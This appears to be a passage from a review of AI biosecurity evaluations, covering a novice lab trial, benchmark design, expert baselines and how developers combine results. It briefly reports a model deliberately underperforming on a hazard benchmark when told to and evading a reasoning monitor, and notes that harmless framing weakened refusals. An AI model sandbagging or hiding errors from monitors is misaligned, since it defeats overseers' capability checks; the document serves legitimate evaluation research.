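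Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of participants with models indicated no difficulty getting past them, although some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

All of these tasks end with an answer or a piece of code. A novice can succeed at them by copying what the model wrote, which isn't possible with an experiment.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial in a real laboratory with models of roughly the same generation (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models,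 the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

The tasks used harmless materials but together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result is better evidence of their capability than of what the public could obtain from them.

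The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models achieved this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The success rate with models was 1.4 percentage points lower than without them, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from roughly −10 to +7 points. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, and the trial makes such a 15-point gain very unlikely. This supports the claim in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. But the risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate. Doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only about 7 points, but if the same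 number of people attempted something harmful, twice as many would succeed.

The trial was too small to settle this because success was rarer than anyone had expected. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ set the tolerated risks of a false positive and a missed effect. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5% level and wanted a 90% chance of detecting the effect, which makes the squared term about 8.6. They planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. The formula gives 72 people per group for those rates, close to the 75 they chose. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, it gives about 350.

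### Partial progress

The results on individual tasks were somewhat better for the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because attendance could depend on how well the work was going, and because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

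After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a substantial gain.

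People with models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people reached the step with a model than without one. The steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who fails to reach one step of a task can't reach the next. Still, progress measures use information that a pass-or-fail result discards, so they would have given the researchers a fuller picture of the many participants who came close.

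Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. The models may still have helped, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Participants' own impressions were also a poor guide to whether the models helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lowered their ratings of how much the models had helped, while people without models raised their ratings of how much models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show movements rather than just describe them.

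### Rereading the failures

Models of about the same age greatly raised novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer but had no detectable effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work. The novices may have lacked manual skill, which would fit one side of the dispute over tacit knowledge, but the models' errors may also have contributed. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the paper on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

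To find out how much this mattered, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. This problem is purely computational, so a model could in principle have solved it for them.

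The original analysis judged this choice by the materials that people requested. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of these counted as having chosen correctly. Only 12 then produced the right DNA, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed in the lab.

Many of them had asked for several pieces, including some that were wrong. Their notebooks showed that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

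| Participants with models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

The notebooks showed where people had gone wrong, and the conversations helped explain why, since models frequently gave incorrect advice. More than half of the 60 had an approach that would have failed even in expert hands. A text-based evaluation could have found this weakness before the trial if it had posed the problem as participants would face it and followed the advice through to a final choice.

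The 41% success rate on the hands-on part comes from the 29 people with a workable approach, who were not a random sample of the novices, so it can't be taken as the rate for novices in general. These 29 may have been more careful or persistent than the rest, which would also have helped them with the hands-on work. If all 31 people with an unworkable approach would have failed even with a workable one, the success rate among the 60 would be 20%. If all 31 would have succeeded, it would be 72%. It would be 41% if they had done as well as the other 29. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the highest likely value, which makes sense if the people who chose badly were, if anything, less skilled.

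The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 29 is about 26% to 59%. Someone who spent weeks following the model's bad advice before finding a workable approach may also have run out of sessions. They would then count as a hands-on failure, even though the advice caused the delay.

Uplift is a difference between groups, so a full explanation would also require knowing how many people in the internet-only group used a workable approach. Hong and colleagues report that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but requests don't reliably show what people used. If the internet-only group made as many wrong choices, bad advice would explain why the models failed to help but would not show that they did harm.

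### Good questions and poor ones

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with newer ones. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. The older models had also been much less reliable when prompts were poor, and novices are the most likely to write poor prompts. The researchers infer that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the questions in most biology benchmarks, using technical terms and including the relevant facts. But a student with a drifting pH meter may type only "the reading is wrong, what do I do?" A model's accuracy in use depends on how accurately it answers each kind of prompt and how often people write that kind. The table gives invented figures for two models, assuming 30% of prompts are clear and 70% are vague.

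| | Clear prompts | Vague prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 78% |

A would score slightly higher than B on a benchmark of clear questions, but B would be far more useful to these novices. If A's developer replaced it with B, the benchmark score would fall even though novices would get much more help.

In RAND's tests of biological software, adding biological detail to a prompt did not reliably improve results, so a longer prompt is not necessarily a better one. A long prompt can still omit the one observation that matters or ask about the wrong step. Evaluators could collect real novices' prompts from a trial and give them to every later model, which would take few resources. These replays would test a model's reply to a given message but not the rest of the exchange, because a novice who got a better first answer would have written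 a different second message. Even with better advice, a novice could still fail at doing the work.

### Persuasion as a contrast

Researchers can observe persuasion directly, because the model acts on the person during the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did.

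In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, so the model was more than three times as effective.

These conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and nearly every one produced a measurable result. Active Site's participants each had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, and only nine completed the core tasks.

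Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether anything in the transcripts predicted persuasion. The average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 experimental conditions. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. When the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The claim count is therefore a transcript score that has been checked against effects on real people, but it explains differences between conditions and may be a poor guide to any single conversation. Checking a biology rubric in the same way would take many laboratory trials.

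Even in this study, the immediate effects were a poor guide to lasting influence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They found no remaining effect on donations. An evaluator concerned about an election months away would also need a follow-up measurement like this one.

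### Trials and the pace of new models

Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in lessons published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the help available to the group with models changed over time.

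A developer can't run such a trial before every release. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. In Righetti's experience, the main obstacle is finding staff. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, comparable to building some leading biology benchmarks.

One trial does not show how much more users achieve when a model's score rises, which is the most important test of a benchmark here. Researchers need results for models with clearly different scores to show that. Active Site's participants could switch between models whenever they liked, so nobody can attribute their results to a particular score. A future trial could randomly assign people to an older model, a newer one or the internet alone. METR says that adding a model is straightforward once participants are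 available, but each group still has to be large enough. If full success remains as rare as it was in 2025, researchers will have to rely largely on partial progress and show that people who get further are also more likely to finish.

A relationship between benchmark scores and what users achieve might not hold for later models. If newer models handle vague prompts better, the same rise in score on a benchmark of clear questions may correspond to a larger gain for novices than before. Rerunning old prompts on new models and running small laboratory pilots could give early warning of this change, but neither would replace a new trial.

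Positive results are also more likely than negative ones to hold for later models. If novices achieve something dangerous with an older model, a more capable successor can probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards are better. A trial that finds no uplift is much weaker evidence about the successor. The evidence about people without models stays useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do with the internet alone, and later studies can now plan around a measured rate.

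Active Site's trial doesn't validate claims about other users or whole projects. It tested novices on separate, simplified tasks in a laboratory that was already set up, and they didn't have to acquire materials. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. A trial with ordinary volunteers may also underestimate what a determined person could do after months of practice with a model. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded an image to it.

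Waiting for the next trial is also safer when a developer can at least partly reverse a release, and METR limits its proposal to such releases. If a trial finds unexpected uplift, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. For the downloaded model, evidence that arrives six months later comes too late.

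## Combining the results into one judgment

The decision on a new model usually has to be based on question sets, written answers, conversations and whatever trials people have run with older models. These often support different conclusions.

### Testing in stages

Testers usually start with the cheapest tests, running fixed question sets first, then open-answer questions, and saving expert dialogues and trials for models whose scores approach a level of concern. Marshall and colleagues cite an early statement of this approach, the BRACE framework, which advises developers to "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" when they check a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

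This order saves experts' time only if some models can stop after the first stage. A low score justifies stopping if all of the following are true:

- The questions test, in an easier form, something that the harmful task requires.
- The model did its best, with good elicitation and few refusals.
- Even the top of the score's confidence interval is below the threshold, and the threshold allows for errors that users could repair.
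- No transcript or other test suggests that the model has the capability.

It is getting harder to check that a model did its best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy on WMDP from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told them to do badly. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. The lower score is also above the 60.5% expert baseline for WMDP's biology questions, so it would do little to suggest that Astra is harmless. But the same drop would change the result of a test with a threshold between 68.9% and 84.8%.

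OpenAI tested Astra's cybersecurity abilities in stages. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a fixed benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of them in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Experts then watched Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so this success alone would have overstated what Astra had done. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

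### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. It ran the later version on four static benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | 0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 0% |
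| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with selected pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

World-Class Biology is the only one of the four with written answers. Its 96 questions cover knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of experts have.

GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on the first three benchmarks and all but one on World-Class Biology, and that specialist had answered only two questions. Specialists often answered only part of a test, which makes their individual scores unreliable. Without partial credit, someone who answers two questions can score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

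SecureBio's margins of 0.2 to 0.6 points for these scores seem to reflect only how much the model's answers varied between runs. If we treat the 96 questions in World-Class Biology as a sample of all the questions SecureBio could have written, the margin is about 10 points. The narrow margins are still useful for comparing two models that have answered the same questions.

SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 two sets of longer tasks with software tools. The first, ABC-Bench, has two tasks on designing DNA fragments and one on programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median specialist but did not set a record on any task. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABC-Bench* that such tests need precisely specified human baselines. In theirs, the specialists had to know both molecular biology and the programming language Python, had up to five hours per task, and couldn't use AI. They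 averaged between 20% and 33%, and some lost points through programming errors, so beating them is not the same as beating a biologist and a programmer who work together. On the second set, a protein design project in nine tasks, GPT-5.5 refused too often for SecureBio to conclude much.

Finally, three specialists talked with both versions to test the models' knowledge and find out which questions they would answer. The models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical details, although presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened a refusal. The models' scientific reasoning impressed the specialists. In one conversation, given a set of samples and a research aim, the later version proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, unpublished study. It also misread some papers and defended its false conclusions until a specialist pointed out the error. A fixed question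 might have revealed the misreading, but not that the model would defend it.

The static benchmarks suggested expert-level knowledge, the results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive, and in the conversations the model often held back. SecureBio weighed these results without averaging them. It concluded that the refusals would probably limit the help novices could get, but that the model could still help experts with sophisticated planning, which it called a critical biosecurity consideration.

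The conclusion about experts is better supported, because the model showed strong reasoning in all three kinds of test. The conclusion about novices depends on whether the model will help them, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past its refusals. The refusals also made it hard for two of the specialists to explore the model's knowledge of their own fields in virology. The conversations were therefore least informative about the subjects where high benchmark scores were most worrying. SecureBio could have separated the model's knowledge from its refusals by testing a version trained not to refuse.

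### How developers reach a decision

OpenAI used a similar set of tests, without the conversations, for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Wallace and colleagues combined four of OpenAI's own biology tests with four from SecureBio, including an earlier, 70-question version of World-Class Biology whose scores are not directly comparable with those from the 96-question version. They tested a version of gpt-oss trained to be as dangerous as possible. It did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one in-house test and worse on the others, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

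Meta also relied on comparisons with other models when it assessed Code World Model (CWM). Nearly all the biology and chemistry tests in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* have listed answers. The exception is BioLP-Bench, in which a model must find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure, and another model grades its written answer. CWM scored 17.7% on this test. On one of Meta's own tests, CWM scored 69.5% when each question had one right answer and 28.7% on a separate set in which several could be right, so an absolute threshold would mean little unless it specified the question format. Meta rated CWM's risk "moderate" because CWM consistently scored no higher than comparable open models.

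Comparing models in this way shows how much a release adds to what people can already download, but not whether the existing models are safe. CWM scored about the same as human specialists on three of SecureBio's tests. One of the models Meta compared it with, gpt-oss-120b, scored 40.7% on the text-only virology questions, well above the specialists' 22%. Small increases can also add up. If a rule lets each release beat the best previous open model by up to 3 points, ten releases could add 30 points without breaking it. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

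For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared four scores with thresholds based on human experts. The adjusted scores count refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Format | Score | Adjusted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple-response | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Open-answer | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
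| TroubleshootingBench | Open-answer | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, because three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, but said that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion. It also ran four tests for the Critical level, which concern help to experts, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of them. OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds for these tests as it learns more.

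The three out of four results that support High are not equally strong evidence. The tacit knowledge test counts towards the three only because of the adjustment, and the adjusted score of 90% is probably too high. GPT-Rosalind-6, the same model with fewer refusals, scored 78.3%, or 85.0% after the adjustment. The model's real ability on this test is probably close to the 80% threshold and could be on either side of it. OpenAI is also considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. Without them, Astra is well above the threshold on one test and below it on the other.

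Other developers have made similar precautionary decisions. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged it below "CB-2", its threshold for helping experts develop novel biological weapons. Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7, which it had judged effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6. Small gains can accumulate here too if developers compare each model only with its predecessor. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for biological weapons but applied precautionary measures anyway.

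### Expert baselines for ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA is the only High test on which Astra fell short of the threshold, which is 54%. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it, gives the result of following it, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI's written version has 108 questions. The threshold is the 80th-percentile score among the 19 scientists with doctorates who provided the expert baseline.

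Expert baselines for ProtocolQA can differ without contradicting one another, partly because the question format varies. Meta used 82 questions in multiple-choice form. An expert baseline for that version can't be used for the written-answer version, because a list of possible answers helps people as well as models.

The other reason is the choice of statistic. The 80th percentile describes an unusually good expert. If the median expert scored 42%, for example, Astra would be about as good as a typical expert and still miss the threshold. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test uses a different statistic, the experts' consensus, which takes the most common expert answer to each question. A consensus can score higher than nearly everyone who contributed to it. If five experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the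 time. A consensus score of 80% may therefore be harder to reach than the score of an 80th-percentile expert.

The 54% figure is also imprecise. With 19 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 80th percentile runs from roughly the eighth-best score to the best. Astra's score on 108 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, so its adjusted result of 45.4% could just reach the threshold.

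ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench lead to different conclusions about Astra mainly because experts performed so differently on them. Astra's unadjusted scores on the two tests are only 7 points apart, but the thresholds are nearly 18 points apart. TroubleshootingBench covers unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves, and experts seem to find its questions much harder. The test may also be closer to the problem that matters, since, as Ho and Berg observe, an attacker with a faulty copy of a published procedure could look up the correct one.

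### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, reviewed eight developers' biological evaluations and concluded that these did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They criticised the saturated benchmarks and secret methods already discussed, and objected that the tests largely do not address sceptics' main reasons for doubt. A written test can't show whether someone has the manual skill for the work or could get a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

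Sceptics may exaggerate these obstacles. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. This makes the danger plausible, but it doesn't show that a high score predicts it. The later trial in a real laboratory tested novices' manual work directly and found no large benefit from mid-2025 models, which is another reason not to treat a high score as proof of uplift.

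A developer can justify a precaution without strong evidence of danger. A moderate probability is enough if the harm would be very large and the burden of the safeguards much smaller. Ho and Berg accept this, and they think Anthropic was largely justified in switching on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Their criticism still matters for what a developer may claim. After a suite of high scores, a developer can fairly say that it can't rule out that the model enables amateurs, but not that the model does enable them. And if every new model triggers the precaution, the tests no longer help anyone decide which models need stronger protection.

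### A worked example

The effect of combining tests is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is "capable", meaning that it could give novices meaningful help with a dangerous project. A benchmark gives a high score to 95% of capable models and 60% of the others. A dialogue evaluation is positive for 80% of capable models and 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a high score:

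0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 40%

The high score raises the probability that the model is capable only from 30% to 40%, because most models that aren't capable also score high. If the tests are independent once we know whether a model is capable, a positive dialogue then raises the probability to 84%, and a negative one lowers it to 13%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, with dialogues only for those that score high.

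| Result | Capable | Not capable | Share capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 15 | 280 | 5% |
| High score, positive dialogue | 228 | 42 | 84% |
| High score, negative dialogue | 57 | 378 | 13% |

A low score on this benchmark is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than a high score is that the model has it, as Ho and Berg say of such tests in general. A low score divides the odds that the model is capable by eight, while a high score multiplies them by only about 1.6. Even so, only 295 of the 1,000 models score low enough to stop there, and the other 705 need dialogues.

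Whether to stop at 5% depends on the stakes. If the harm from leaving a capable model unprotected would be ten times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards work, a developer should apply them whenever the probability is above 10%. It could then skip them after a low score, but would need them after a high score, even if the dialogue was negative. Applying safeguards only after a positive dialogue would leave 72 of the 300 capable models unprotected.

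Refusals or deliberate underperformance can undermine the decision to stop. If 20% of capable models scored low instead of 5%, 60 of the 340 low-scoring models (18%) would be capable. That is well above the limit, so a low score would no longer justify leaving out the safeguards.

### When the tests share their errors

The 84% figure assumes that, among models that aren't capable, those with high benchmark scores are no more likely than the rest to impress people in conversation. That is doubtful, because a model trained on a lot of biology text may do well on both tests without being much help with laboratory work. In the extreme case, every model with a positive dialogue would also have a high benchmark score. The score would then add no information to a positive dialogue, and the probability that the model is capable would be 77%, the same as with the dialogue alone.

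The error is larger if the tester measured the 10% false-positive rate on weaker models. If the dialogue gives a false positive for 30% of high-scoring models that lack the capability, a positive result means only a 64% chance that the model has it.

Dependence matters most when a suite contains several similar tests. Four high scores on benchmarks like the one in the example would raise the probability from 30% to 73% if their errors were independent. If the last three only repeated what the first had shown, the probability would stay at the 40% reached after the first score. Real suites probably fall between these extremes. SecureBio modelled its molecular biology and pathogen tests on its virology test, so a model that is good at that kind of question will tend to do well on all three. A suite gains more from a different kind of test than from a fourth question set of the same kind. Different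 people should also write and grade each kind, since an expert who wrongly believes a method works could make the same mistake in a rubric and in a conversation.

A tester rarely knows any of these probabilities, but can try several plausible values to see which probabilities affect the decision. If the developer would apply the same safeguards at 64% and at 84%, it doesn't need to work out how dependent the tests are.

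### When the formats disagree

A model may score high on fixed questions but do badly in dialogues because it knows the facts but fails to ask about what the user has left out, or because the benchmark contains clues that a conversation doesn't. It may also have refused more in the dialogues, or the testers may have conducted them poorly. If the dialogues are more worrying than the benchmark score, the testers should check whether the user supplied the answers and whether refusals or a faulty answer key lowered the score. If an independent expert confirms that a transcript contains correct and dangerous guidance that didn't come from the user, a low average on a question set isn't a reason to dismiss that finding.

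When the two evaluations disagree, the tester can look for the cause by putting the same problems in both formats. The tester can take 20 fixed questions that the model answered correctly and run each as a dialogue in which the user knows only the symptoms. If the model still solves most of them, the evaluations probably disagreed because they covered different topics. If it now fails, the model is having trouble with the conversation itself.

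Liu and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind when they tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did better in the laboratory than in simulation, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The researchers think this is because a human assistant in the laboratory kept showing the model its error messages until its code ran, while in the simulation the model had to check its own work and often didn't do so thoroughly. Three attempts are a small sample, and the laboratory used a newer robot, but the result is a good example of how a test without feedback can underestimate what a model can do with a little help.

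An average would hide such differences. Astra scored far above the threshold in virology but far below it on the tacit knowledge test, where it refused so many questions that refusals largely explain the low score. Its four unadjusted scores average 52.2% and the four thresholds average 50.4%, which makes Astra look borderline on everything. Averaging also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another, although the tests differ in difficulty and in how easy it is to guess correctly.

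How to treat a low result depends on what the tests measure. If they cover different essential steps of a project, the weakest result matters most, because failure at any one step stops the project, even if the model gives strong advice on the others. If they measure the same ability, the strongest valid result matters most, because it shows what the model can do when a test elicits that ability. OpenAI aims all four of its High tests at what it considers one of the main obstacles for novices, learning practical laboratory skills, so Astra's shortfall on ProtocolQA is weak reassurance.

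### What a report should disclose

Published model reports let outsiders review a developer's methods, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes, but only if they contain enough detail. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In a planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. No model could have crossed the threshold unless scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores, though publishing it would not have helped an attacker.

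For each test, readers need the details that McCaslin and colleagues' standard calls for. To judge the overall decision, they also need to know:

- what the developer would have done if the results had been different, written down before testing
- how many tests must exceed their thresholds, and whether some count for more than others
- the scores before and after any adjustment for refusals
- which statistic each expert baseline uses, how many experts it comes from and which questions they answered
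- which tests share question writers, graders or material
- every test the developer ran, including those that pointed the other way
- which tests the developer has dropped since the last model, and why

OpenAI did some of this well in its report on Astra. It published both sets of scores, described each threshold, and gave final results for two Critical tests it was retiring. But it did not explain why three tests out of four were enough for High, or whether two would have been. The baseline for TroubleshootingBench is also somewhat unclear. OpenAI describes a set of 156 questions, but Wallace and colleagues say the experts answered only 52, one for each procedure. If Astra answered all 156, its score and the threshold are based on different sets of questions.

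An outside assessor should also say how long it had access and whether the developer changed the model afterwards. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, so its results apply to the released model only if that model is similar enough to the versions tested. A developer can check this by rerunning the fixed questions on the final version, but if the model's refusals have changed, specialists will also need to repeat some of the conversations.
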